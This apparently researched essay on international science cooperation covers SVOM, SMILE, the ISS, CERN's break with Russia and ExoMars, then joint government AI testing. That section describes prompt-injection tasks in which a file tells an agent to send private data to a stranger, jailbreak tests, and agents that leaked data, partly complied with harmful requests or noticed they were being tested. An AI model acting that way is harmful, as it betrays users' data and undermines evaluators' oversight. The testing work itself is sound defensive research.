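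A Chinese rocket launched SVOM on 22 June 2024, three years later than the partners had planned a decade earlier. Cordier, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *The SVOM mission* that it had detected 191 confirmed gamma-ray bursts by the end of October 2025. ECLAIRs detected 68 of them, which the team considers in line with its target of locating 200 in three years. Light from one burst, detected in March 2025, had travelled for about 13 billion years.

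Removing the American parts therefore didn't prevent good science. It did delay the project, though nobody has measured how much of the delay came from export rules rather than the ordinary difficulties of building a satellite.

### SMILE's two halves

ESA and the Chinese Academy of Sciences divided the Smile satellite into two nearly separate parts. The Chinese part steers, powers and propels the satellite. The European part, the payload module, carries three of the four scientific instruments and has its own control unit, power distribution and radio link for sending scientific data to the ground. Thales Alenia Space, which worked on the early design, called this module "fully independent".

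The partners settled the payload module's interfaces before they had a company to build it. ESA's *Request for Information (RFI) for the provision of the payload module* (2015), which invited European companies to express interest, already came with summaries of the documents that specified the interfaces with the four instruments and with the ground. Airbus built the module in Spain.

Carole Mundell, ESA's science director, told Asia Times in July 2025 that each European component went through the normal export licensing of the country it came from, such as Britain or Belgium. She added that ESA follows American rules when it works with NASA. ESA's member states had also approved the cooperation with China, so her staff did not have to decide whether it was politically acceptable.

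Assembling the satellite at ESA's technical centre in the Netherlands gave Europe further protection, because the European flight module never had to enter China. The Chinese half flew there from Shanghai in December 2024, and the complete satellite then went to French Guiana for launch on a European rocket. A model of the European module did go to China for tests in 2022, when pandemic travel rules meant European engineers had to help over the internet.

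China took on the difficulties of exporting instead. According to ESA's *When two become one*, no one had exported a satellite platform from China to Europe before. The airport, the airline and both countries' aviation authorities had to give special permission, and the paperwork for the ammonia in the satellite's cooling pipes delayed the flight.

In January 2025, shortly before lifting the European module, Airbus engineers noticed that some cables would partly cover the bolts, so they put several bolts in place first. They then lowered the module towards the Chinese platform with a hoist. When the gap was 20 centimetres, the Chinese team took over and completed the attachment. Solving the bolt problem required people from both sides to be in the same room, but nobody had to reveal a design.

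Smile launched on 19 May 2026, four years later than ESA had planned in 2015. In September, the ESA teams reported that the X-ray camera, the main European instrument, worked well but picked up too much stray light when pointed towards the Earth. They were changing its settings and software with the Chinese team that operates the satellite, and expected the stray light to be lowest in mid-October. Other results so far are promising. The ultraviolet camera, whose development China led, can film the northern lights for 45 hours at a time, and Xinhua reported the first detailed measurements of magnetic fields and charged particles from the satellite's very high orbit.

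### Do bans slow a rival down?

Supporters of bans can point to electronics. Satellites need chips that withstand radiation, and the United States has long kept its best ones from China. MERICS, a Berlin research institute that studies China, judges that China is now basically self-sufficient in these chips but still lags behind the leading Western firms. It also thinks European expertise may have helped China develop satellite internet, which has military uses. If contact helps a rival, cutting it off should set the rival back somewhat.

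The opposing case rests on what China has built without American help. It has its own space station, has brought back samples from both the near and far sides of the Moon, and plans to launch a mission in 2028 to fetch samples from Mars, according to SpaceNews' *After cooperation on SMILE mission, ESA and China chart parallel but separate paths* (2026). In 2016, the Inspector General put China's annual space budget at about $5 billion, and an estimate for 2024 is nearly $20 billion. The figures come from different sources and may not count the same things, but few observers doubt that spending has grown a lot.

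These achievements show that the bans did not stop China, but not how fast it would have moved with American cooperation. Exclusion may also have made its leaders more willing to pay for their own station. Europe offers a partial comparison, because it did cooperate and China still developed its own programme. ESA and China have no joint successor to Smile. One of the twelve proposals that lost to Smile, from Dutch, Polish and Chinese scientists, was to put small radio satellites around the Moon. China has since adopted the idea as its own mission, with ten satellites. Money and political will seem to have mattered more to China's progress than foreign cooperation.

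Controlling a specific part that is hard to make, such as a radiation-proof chip, probably delays another country's progress somewhat. A ban on joint science causes much less delay, since most of what it blocks is already public or restricted by export rules. People also disagree about how much American controls on AI chips delay other countries and how much they encourage self-reliance.

Controls also change what friendly countries buy. In a 2014 US government survey, 35 percent of American space suppliers reported losing sales because of export rules between 2009 and 2012, worth 1 to 2 billion dollars in total. More than a fifth said the rules had encouraged foreign customers to design American parts out of their products. Dutch Ruppersberger, a Maryland congressman, blamed ITAR for a fall in the American share of world space exports from 72 to 27 percent over 15 years, though many in the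 industry thought other causes had contributed.

Brazil was among the countries trying to avoid American technology, according to press reports that the Inspector General cited in 2016, and companies selling it space equipment had to keep their products largely free of American parts. This is a sensible precaution for a country that builds satellites with China, because a listed American component in a Brazilian camera could keep the camera off a CBERS satellite, which has to travel to a Chinese launch site. But once Brazilian or French engineers have found another supplier, the United States can no longer control where the finished instrument goes.

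## What happens when a partner leaves or is shut out

The French engineers took American parts out of SVOM in case a supplier refused to provide them. A joint mission can also lose a partner, which may run out of money, elect a government with other priorities, or start a war that makes the others unwilling to work with it. The damage depends mostly on how much the partners rely on one another.

Partners depend on each other when each holds a part that the other needs, as India and the United States did on NISAR. When only one partner holds such a part, the dependence is one-sided, and the partner that can leave with little loss has power over the other. Britain's AI testers have this one-sided dependence on American companies, as an interruption in their access to American models showed.

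### On or off the critical path

Cautious designers keep foreign partners off the critical path, as with the European and Japanese laboratories on the space station. Without them the station would have been smaller, with less room for research, but it would still have flown. A project designed this way survives the loss of a partner, but it also gives that partner little influence and little reason to stay when money is short.

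The United States brought Russia into its space station project in 1993. American officials wanted Russia's hardware, but they also wanted Russian rocket engineers to have work at home so that they would not sell their skills to countries building missiles. Russia's essential role tied both sides to the project more firmly than a visiting laboratory would have.

According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, this dependence raised concerns at the time about Russian reliability and the partnership's political and economic effects. Some of the concern was justified. Zvezda, the Russian module with the first living quarters and the main engines, reached orbit in July 2000, more than two years late, largely because the Russian government had not paid the module's builders. NASA had meanwhile paid for a backup control module that never flew.

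### The space station after the invasion

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the two halves of the International Space Station still depended on each other. The Russian segment has the thrusters that raise the station's orbit as it sinks and turn the station when it needs a strong push. Russian cargo ships refuel the thrusters. The American segment has gyroscopes that hold the station steady without using fuel, and solar arrays that supply most of the electricity, including some for the Russian side. At least one American and one Russian must be aboard at all times to run the two segments.

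Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, asked publicly that February who would keep the station from falling out of control if the West blocked cooperation. In July his successor, Yuri Borisov, told President Putin that Russia would leave the project "after 2024". He gave no date, and NASA said it had received no formal notice, which the 1998 agreement requires a year in advance. That same month, the two agencies agreed that each would carry one person from the other's country on its flights without payment, so that each segment would always have someone to run it.

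Russia later committed to the station until 2028, while the other partners had settled on 2030. In July 2026, the heads of the two agencies met at the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan, and Russia agreed to stay until 2030 as well, according to *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026). The seat exchange will continue until then. The two governments also have a joint plan to bring the station down in a controlled descent at the end of 2030, according to Interfax's *Russia, U.S. draft joint program to complete ISS project in late 2030* (2026).

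Even that date may change. In October, Russia's first deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, told the upper house of parliament that the partners were discussing extending the station's operation to 2032, according to Sputnik's *俄副总理：俄正在与伙伴国讨论国际空间站延期运行至2032年的问题* (2026). Russia still plans to start launching modules for its own station in 2028.

The partnership has lasted beyond the original target of 2024, but the partners do not get on very well. For several years, air has leaked through cracks in a tunnel that connects the Russian segment to a docking port. NASA told Congress in March 2026 that the leaks had stopped, but they came back. In June, five of the seven people aboard sheltered in an American capsule, ready to evacuate, while the other two prepared for extensive repairs. The South China Morning Post's *Astronauts take shelter as air leaks worsen on International Space Station*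 (2026) reports that the agencies disagreed about how to mend the cracks. Roscosmos eventually applied more sealant, and the crew soon returned to normal work. The two agencies still disagree about how dangerous the leaks are. Because the tunnel belongs to Russia, NASA can press for a repair but cannot carry one out.

### CERN lets its agreements lapse

CERN needed Russia much less. Two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status and barred new projects with Russian institutes. Existing work continued under cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus, each due to expire in 2024. Such agreements run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives six months' written notice (CERN, 2023).

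The CERN Council voted on 15 December 2023 to let its agreements with Russia and Belarus end. The ballot was secret, but The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia* (2024) reports that 17 of the 23 member states voted for termination, one more than the required two-thirds majority. Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained. Cooperation with Belarus ended on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November, according to the official record in the CERN Council's *Two-Hundred-and-Fourteenth Session of the Council* (2023).

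About 1,000 Russian and Belarusian scientists worked with CERN before the war. The number had fallen to about 850 by August 2023 and 500 by the time of the vote, partly because people were moving to institutes elsewhere. The decision applied to institutions, so a Russian physicist with a job at a German university could stay. CERN's managers had told the Council that 55 scientists were "mission critical" for running the collider, and gave them priority when helping people look for new posts. *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (Physics Today, 2024) reports that about 90 had found positions in Europe or the United States by late 2024. Some of the others had signed statements against the war and would have been in danger at home.

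Young people had fewer options. About 100 doctoral students had to leave, though they kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses.

The money was easier to replace. Russia had paid 2.3 million Swiss francs a year towards running the experiments, about 4.5 percent of the total, and other states took over these payments. Russia had also promised equipment for an upgrade of the collider. The Moscow Times (2024) valued the missing equipment at 40 million francs and reported that CERN had agreed to fill the gap and expected no delay. Physics Today gives 50 million for the accelerator and the experiments together. Even the higher figure is about 4 percent of what CERN's members owe for 2026, and CERN could spread it over several years.

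Russia's earlier contributions stayed in place. Part of the CMS detector contains brass from more than a million old Soviet navy shell casings, delivered in 2002 and 2003, and nobody proposed removing it. Russian specialists' knowledge was harder to keep, and ATLAS spent the last months of the agreement moving their tasks to other institutes. Joachim Mnich, then CERN's director for research and computing, thought this had worked in most cases but that science might suffer in a few.

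### Names on the papers

CERN's experiments also had to decide how to credit people from Russian institutes, which many of their colleagues no longer wanted to name. In spring 2023, the experiments agreed to leave those institutes out of the author lists on their papers.

Parsamyan and Tessarotto (2023) proposed a way for COMPASS, a smaller CERN experiment, to keep giving public credit to scientists at Russian and Belarusian institutes but not to their governments. Papers would describe these scientists only as working at an institute covered by a cooperation agreement with CERN, and the journal would receive the full list of institutes in a form hidden from readers. Papers would not thank Russian or Belarusian funding agencies, but the agencies could ask the experiment for a certificate of their contribution.

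Physicists who returned to Russian institutes stay on the author lists for a year, the same as anyone else who leaves. That is a short time for those who built equipment that will take data for another decade. The physicist John Ellis, who worked at CERN for 38 years, saw a threat to people's right to sign results they helped produce.

### The exception at Dubna

The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow, is an intergovernmental organisation with 16 member countries, mostly in eastern Europe and Asia, and has its own agreement with CERN. CERN's spokesman said the institute was treated differently because of its international character, according to Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*. Ukraine's delegate to the CERN Council, Borys Grynyov, objected that Russia dominated the institute and that some of its research had military uses. Russia does provide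 nearly 80 percent of the institute's budget and 93 percent of its employees.

The voting rule probably mattered as much as the argument. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) reports that in June 2024, 13 of CERN's 23 member states voted to end the agreement. Only Hungary clearly opposed ending it, and many states abstained. Because ending the agreement required 16 votes, an abstention had the same effect as a vote to keep it.

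The exception for the Dubna institute is narrow. CERN's 2022 restrictions still apply, so the two laboratories start no new projects together and CERN gives no passes to newcomers from Dubna. About 270 of the institute's employees could continue with existing work. Mikhail Kovalchuk, who runs the Kurchatov Institute, a large Russian nuclear research centre, narrowed the exception further by forbidding his staff to join the Dubna institute to keep working at CERN. He called the return of Russian specialists a "gift", while Russia's foreign ministry called CERN's decision "absolutely unacceptable". Without new people, the link with Dubna will weaken as the current staff retire.

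Critics of the break worry most about its effect on countries that had nothing to do with the war. The Science4Peace physicists asked whether China or countries in Africa and the Middle East would still put money and people into projects that might later exclude them. It is too early to tell. CERN has gained two full members since the vote, Estonia and Slovenia, but they had little reason to fear exclusion. Gerson Sher, who spent decades managing American scientific exchanges with the Soviet Union and its successors, supports a boycott of any institute that helps the war effort and expects relations to resume when the war ends.

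### ExoMars loses two partners

ExoMars is a European programme to look for traces of past life on Mars. Its rover, Rosalind Franklin, will drill below the surface, where radiation has done less damage to any traces. ESA has lost its main partner on the programme twice, and the stronger and friendlier of the two partners left first.

ESA and NASA agreed in 2009 to explore Mars together, with American rockets and an American landing system for the rover. In February 2012, the White House proposed cutting NASA's spending on planetary science by about a fifth, partly because the Webb telescope had run far over budget. NASA withdrew, leaving ESA with no way to get its rover to Mars. This broke no binding promise, because NASA's foreign commitments depend on the money Congress votes each year. Neither agency had paid the other, so there was nothing to refund.

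Russia took NASA's place in 2013, offering two rockets and a landing platform in return for room for its own instruments. An orbiter flew in 2016, but the rover slipped from 2018 to 2020 and then to 2022, partly because of parachute problems. The rover was almost ready to travel to the launch site when Russia invaded Ukraine. ESA suspended the partnership within weeks and ended it that summer.

This time ESA decided to have the landing platform built in Europe. It chose Airbus, which is building it in Stevenage, England, where the company assembled the rover, according to Ferra.ru's *Airbus создаст посадочную площадку для марсохода* (2025). ESA also went back to NASA, which agreed in May 2024 to supply braking engines, heaters and the launch. The rover should leave in late 2028 and land in 2030, so losing Russia delayed the mission by about six years. Earth and Mars line up for a flight only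 about every 26 months, and a new lander could not be ready for the next two opportunities. Ferra.ru puts the mission at hundreds of millions of euros but gives no price for the platform.

NASA nearly left again in 2025, when the Trump administration tried to drop the agreement (Wicho 2026, *Un Falcon Heavy lanzará el rover europeo Rosalind Franklin hacia Marte*). In April 2026 NASA hired SpaceX to launch the rover on a Falcon Heavy, the fourth rocket in the programme's plans, and in June it delivered the first braking engines.

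The same 2025 budget proposal would have ended another joint Mars project, Mars Sample Return, which was to bring Martian rocks to Earth on a spacecraft that ESA was building. In January 2026 Congress stopped funding the existing programme, and ESA had to find another use for its spacecraft.

### Does interdependence protect cooperation?

Supporters of joint science often say that partners who need each other will keep working together through a political crisis. The argument has four premises:

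- Each partner needs something that the other holds.
- Neither can replace it quickly or cheaply.
- The people who decide whether to break off will feel the loss.
- They mind the loss more than they want the break.

The station met the condition of mutual need, but CERN did not, because Russian physicists needed the collider far more than CERN needed Russia. On ExoMars, Europe needed Russian parts but still broke off the partnership. ESA knew that it had no other lander or rocket ready, and it accepted the delay. One-sided dependence therefore makes leaving more damaging for the dependent partner, but a government that is angry enough will leave anyway.

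A partner becomes easier to replace with time, especially after a scare. NASA paid Russia to carry its astronauts for nine years, until SpaceX began flying crews in 2020. In 2022 an American cargo ship raised the orbit of the International Space Station in a test, and in 2024 NASA hired SpaceX to build the vehicle that will bring the station down. Each step reduced what NASA would lose if Russia left. When a project relies on the partners' need for each other to protect it, both sides have a reason to reduce that need.

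The decision at CERN mostly hurt people who had not made it. Delegates voted on instructions from their governments, while laboratories lost colleagues and students lost their places. A senior diplomat told The Geneva Observer that the mood had been "sanction first and ask questions second". Losing a space station would affect a government more directly, because the government would have to explain the loss to the public.

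A serious objection to using the station as evidence is that it may have survived because leaving was physically dangerous. People live aboard it, and more than 400 tonnes of metal would fall somewhere on Earth if nobody controlled its orbit. If that is why it survived, we can learn little from it about projects that partners can abandon without endangering lives.

The objection explains 2022 well, when a sudden break could have put the crew at risk, but it explains the later extensions less well. Russia could have left in an orderly way by giving a year's notice and either handing over its modules or helping to bring the station down early. Instead, it agreed to stay until 2030 and is now talking about 2032. Its cosmonauts have nowhere else to go until the new Russian station is ready, which is ordinary dependence.

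The ITER fusion reactor in France is a better test because it has no crew. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia still has a role there despite the European Union's sanctions. Each member makes parts that the others have not learned to make, and in the autumn of 2022, during the war, Russia shipped one of the reactor's giant ring-shaped magnets to France. But the ITER agreement has no procedure for expelling a member, so the partnership may have survived as much because of its legal terms as because the members need each other's parts. CERN's agreements with Russia had an expiry date, and its member governments chose not to renew them.

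## How countries test AI systems together today

Governments that test AI models together mostly share methods, test questions and software. They have no shared facility, such as a reactor or space station, to keep them in one project. Nine countries and the European Union do this testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which they set up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members.

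The Network's members confirmed its new name at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, when Britain also became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The name no longer includes "safety", and the members now describe their subject as the science of measuring and evaluating AI. This aim is narrower and probably easier for governments that disagree about what safe AI would be.

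By then the Network had run three joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in them and reports finding no later tests up to October 2026.

| | Late 2024 | Early 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | two for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking, all unnamed |
| Subject | school maths, reading, multilingual ability | harmful requests, hacking | fraud, data leaks, hacking |
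| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Who ran the models | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Britain, Japan, Australia | Singapore, Britain, Australia, France, South Korea, European Union |
| Main software | Inspect and Moonshot | Moonshot for languages, Inspect for hacking | Moonshot for fraud and leaks, Inspect for hacking |

Inspect comes from Britain's AI Security Institute and Moonshot from Singapore. Both programs put questions to a model, record its answers and score them.

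### Three scores for one model

In the first test, institutes in different countries checked whether they could examine the same model and compare their results. They chose Llama-3.1 405B, whose weights the American company Meta had published, so they didn't need anyone's permission. They tested it on three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers.

On the school maths problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Britain measured 94.8 percent correct answers, the United States 96.4 and Singapore 89.9. The teams exchanged code and read the model's answers together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported two causes for the gap: the programs differed in how they extracted the final answer from the model's text, and in how much the model could write before they cut it off. After the correction,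 Singapore's score was 96.2 percent. Its first score had implied nearly three times as many mistakes. A team working alone might never have noticed the problem, since 89.9 percent is a believable score.

The second benchmark was a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The teams' scores differed because they had prompted the model differently. Britain and Singapore gave it basic instructions, while the American team had it reason step by step and spent extra time improving the wording of its instructions. On a scale that rewards complete answers and penalises superfluous ones, the American team scored 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and Britain 73.3. All three scores are valid, because testing with plain instructions shows what a casual user would get and testing with refined ones shows what a patient user could get. The patient user's results matter more when testing whether a model could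 help someone build a weapon.

The American team also tested the model on questions in 14 languages. It did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had written all its worked examples in English, so the scores reflected the testers' weaknesses as well as the model's. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Ten languages and an automatic judge

The members put that conclusion into practice in their second test, published in February 2025. Singapore and Japan led the language part. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, and checked machine translations by hand. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards).

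Singapore ran all the prompts through two open-weight models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2. Another AI model then judged whether each answer was acceptable, as did people who knew the language. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin runs on their own systems to see whether the computing set-up affected the results.

Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though every language stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, models sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions.

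The automatic judge was less reliable than the testers needed. It disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 percent in Japanese. Its reliability matters for joint testing because machines can grade thousands of answers cheaply, while few institutes employ speakers of languages such as Telugu. The human judgements were also limited, since many languages had only a few reviewers, who sometimes changed their minds on a second reading.

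Britain led the hacking part and ran Mistral Large on Inspect. France had developed one of the two benchmarks for internal use, so it had to trust Britain with the test. Japan and South Korea translated hacking tasks. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the members had learned from the maths scores and agreed on the wording of the hacking prompts before they started, which saved them time afterwards.

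### Testing agents

In the third test, the institutes examined AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The members published the results when they met in Vancouver in July 2025. The United States did not take part in the test, although the hacking teams used a version of a benchmark that its institute had written.

Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Each agent got 156 tasks in each language. Some were plainly criminal, such as obtaining a fake passport. In others, the user made a harmless request, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. A third kind could lead the agent to leak information by accident, such as publishing a set of posts when one contained a password. The tools were simulated, so no agent could do real damage.

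*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger model behaved safely in about 46 percent of the tasks on average, and the smaller one in about 23 percent. Some scores in the earlier conversation test reached 99 percent, but the comparison is rough because the models and tasks were different. An agent could also fail a harmless task by refusing it or misusing a tool, so a low score does not always mean dangerous behaviour.

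In the second test, the testers felt that seeing the automatic judge's verdict could influence the human reviewers, so this time they hid the verdicts from them, much as particle physicists blind their analyses to avoid bias. The two automatic judges disagreed with people on 15 to 41 percent of the tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient. For example, a judge might pass an agent that had started on a criminal task and then stopped to ask a question, where a person would fail it.

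France ran a variation with another model and simpler instructions for the judge. South Korea varied the size of the models and found that larger ones usually behaved more safely, with one exception it could not explain. It also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on safety.

Britain led the hacking part. Its institute, Australia's institute and the European Union's AI Office all started with the same basic run, and each then changed different settings. The shared starting point let them tell which change caused a difference. Most settings mattered little. Doubling the amount of text an agent could produce barely helped, and ten attempts at a task gave hardly more certainty than five. Randomness worsened one model's results but not the other's. The choice of benchmark made the biggest difference, so a government learns very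 little from reading that a model solved 40 percent of hacking tasks unless it knows which tasks were used.

Some of the agents also noticed that they were in a simulation. One filled in an application with an invented identity and added a reminder to use such simulations responsibly. Seah and colleagues suggest making the tools more realistic. That should help when crude details in the tools reveal the test, but not when an agent suspects a test for other reasons.

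### Singapore and South Korea build two test systems

The Singaporean and South Korean institutes have since run a further test without the other members. Published in June 2026, it examined how agents handle sensitive data when nobody is attacking them, in work such as preparing for a new employee's arrival or processing a refund. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes agreed on 12 tasks, then each built its own simulated workplace to run them in and its own simulated user, played by another AI model, whom the agent could ask for details.

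The design resembles that of ATLAS and CMS at CERN. If both institutes find the same fault, it probably lies in the agent. As at CERN, the two shared some things, including the tasks and the main features of the grading, so a badly written task would have misled both institutes.

The institutes wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions for each task, such as whether the agent had put a password in an email. They graded correctness and safety separately, because an agent that fails to send any email cannot leak anything by email and would otherwise look safe. They also counted how often this happened.

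None of the three agents completed every task both correctly and safely. They often completed the task but opened records they didn't need or sent information to the wrong person.

### What members without a leading model contributed

The United States is the only member that is home to the companies with the strongest models, yet Singapore and Britain each led part of every one of the three joint tests. A country can therefore do well in this work with skilled staff and good software, much as Russia could run a space station without being rich.

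Other members had smaller parts. Adan and colleagues sorted them by whether they helped to design a test and whether they ran a model. Australia ran models in both of the later tests. Canada translated and reviewed text in Cantonese and Farsi and helped to analyse the hacking results. The reports do not mention Canada or Kenya, the only African member, running a model.

Kenya's role grew between the second test and the third. In the second, its staff reviewed answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools for them. France was the only other member outside the leading institutes to contribute new tasks. Kenya was therefore responsible for work it could have got wrong, as Brazil was when it learned to build cameras, but it did not run the tests itself. Singapore ran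 the Kenyan tasks on Moonshot, using its own scoring system.

Adan and colleagues argue that participants in this position add content to a test without gaining the ability to repeat it or decide what it measures. They recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test. They have good evidence of who did what, but weaker evidence of why. The reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other participants' work. Canada may have chosen its role, since it is rich enough to run models, and Kenya may have chosen its role too.

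It is also unclear how much the lead institutes could withhold. The weights of both models in the second test are public, and anyone can download the prompts with Moonshot. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years, but it seems to lack its own computing power. Adan and colleagues found no public record of dedicated hardware. The institute could fix that with money for computers, but not with better terms from Singapore.

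### The guidance from Seoul

In July 2026, the Network met in Seoul alongside a large machine-learning conference and completed its first best-practice document, written for organisations that test models made by others. Much of the advice follows from problems members had in their own tests. The document advises evaluators to record every setting, keep full logs, start with small trial runs and check automatic judges against human judgments.

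The Network's *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026) also borrows the principle of blind analysis, though it doesn't use the term. It recommends that evaluators split their questions into three separate sets: a handful for exploring, most of the rest for improving their prompts, and a last set, typically 20 to 30 percent of the questions, for the final score. Only the last set should count toward that score, and evaluators should not look at it until they have stopped adjusting. Otherwise they might keep changing the prompts to suit those particular questions.

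The document covers only automated tests of what a model can do. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave or how much it would help a person do harm, and guidance on interpreting the results. It also mostly leaves out agents, which the members plan to address next. The omitted subjects worry governments most, so the members agreed first on the least political part.

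UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes accompanying essays published by three members. Singapore wrote about testing whole products instead of bare models. France advised institutes with little money to ask first which decision a test would inform. Canada proposed that evaluators be open about their purpose and methods but withhold details that could help an attacker, such as questions about chemical or biological weapons. NISAR's partners follow a similar principle, sharing the radar's results but keeping its inner workings private. The line is harder to draw in AI testing because the questions are both the measuring instrument and the information that needs protecting.

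### Britain loses early access to American models

The Network's tests rarely depended on a company's cooperation, because most of the models had public weights. Britain's institute also tests new models from the leading American companies before their public release, which requires the companies to give it access.

This arrangement broke down in September 2026. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) adds that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted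 a model to the British institute.

According to Kelly, a senior American official told Politico that the developers were American and that the government had followed the same policy for each new frontier model. But the British institute had typically tested models before release, so either the policy was new or nobody had enforced it strictly. The government wanted to examine the models first, and the official did not accuse Britain of leaking or misusing anything.

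On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request and that developers could again give Britain early access. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The dates come from press reports, and most of the detail comes from unnamed sources. By those dates, the interruption lasted at least a little over two weeks, and longer if it included the earlier Anthropic model.

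Two weeks matters because a test before release can still change what a company does, for instance by leading it to add a safeguard, while a later test can only describe a model that people are already using. The reversal allows companies to share their models with Britain but gives Britain no right to them, so a company or a later administration could still prevent access.

The episode resembles NASA's departure from ExoMars more than Russia's, because the partner that withdrew was an ally acting for domestic reasons and Britain had nothing of equal value to withhold. It could have withheld its tests, which the American companies find useful, but then it would have known even less about the models.

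### New ties between institutes

On 13 October Britain and Canada renewed an AI security partnership that dates from May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists work on common standards, regular exchanges on what new models can do, and more information sharing. The two governments can send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. By contrast, the Network has no ready-made way to pass on secrets.

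The partnership includes weaker commitments on joint testing. Britain and Canada will be "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Canada has no recorded model run in the Network's tests, so sending staff to the British institute for a few months might help it more than another report, because they could learn to run tests by taking part in them.

Japan and South Korea held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October, with 30 researchers and engineers from the two institutes. The South Koreans presented their work on attacking models with images and sound as well as text. The Japanese described a project to build benchmarks for AI in Japan, with groups working on subjects such as bias, disinformation and agents. The two institutes also discussed how to test models across languages and cultures, a problem they share because most safety tests are first developed in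 English.

*日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026) notes that the official announcement of the first joint technical meeting between the Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes mentions no signed agreement and no plan for joint work. According to the same article, Japan's institute had already signed memoranda of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025 and with OpenAI in May 2026. A national institute may need an agreement with an American company more urgently than one with a neighbouring country, because the company has the models to be tested.

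### The United States and China

The United States and China, which have the strongest models, do not test AI systems together. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to two smaller steps. They will hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and set up a channel through which each government can contact the other about AI incidents. Both governments announced the plans on 26 September and said the dialogue would meet by the end of November.

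Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. The Chinese statement was a single page with few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In the engineers' terms, the two governments had agreed to have an interface but had not yet specified it. The American and Soviet docking teams spent far more time specifying their interface than deciding to dock.

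Even a vague channel has some value. If an AI agent built in one country broke into a hospital's computers in the other, officials would want to know quickly whether it was an attack or an accident. Two rivals can agree to such a channel because officials can find this out without exchanging models, benchmarks or code. Neither government would learn from it how dangerous the other's models are.

### Twenty-one countries call for compulsory tests

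A few days before the Washington announcement, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission called for tighter control of the most advanced models. They launched their statement at the UN General Assembly on 21 September, and the Dutch government published it the next day. They want testing before release to be mandatory, and they want companies to give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and countries in every region to have access to evaluations they can trust. They say UN members should consider a new international body to set standards and check that companies and states comply.

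The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Network is therefore split between Australia, Canada, the European Union and Singapore, which support compulsory testing in this form, and at least four other members that have not signed. Britain's decision not to sign does not necessarily mean it opposes the call, since its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement when his country chairs the G20 in 2027.

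The signatories could make tests a condition of selling a model in their own markets, but they could not easily make an American or Chinese company hand over a model before its release at home. This matters because, as the dispute over British access shows, the US government could interrupt a foreign institute's testing with a request.

### Which of these activities are collaboration

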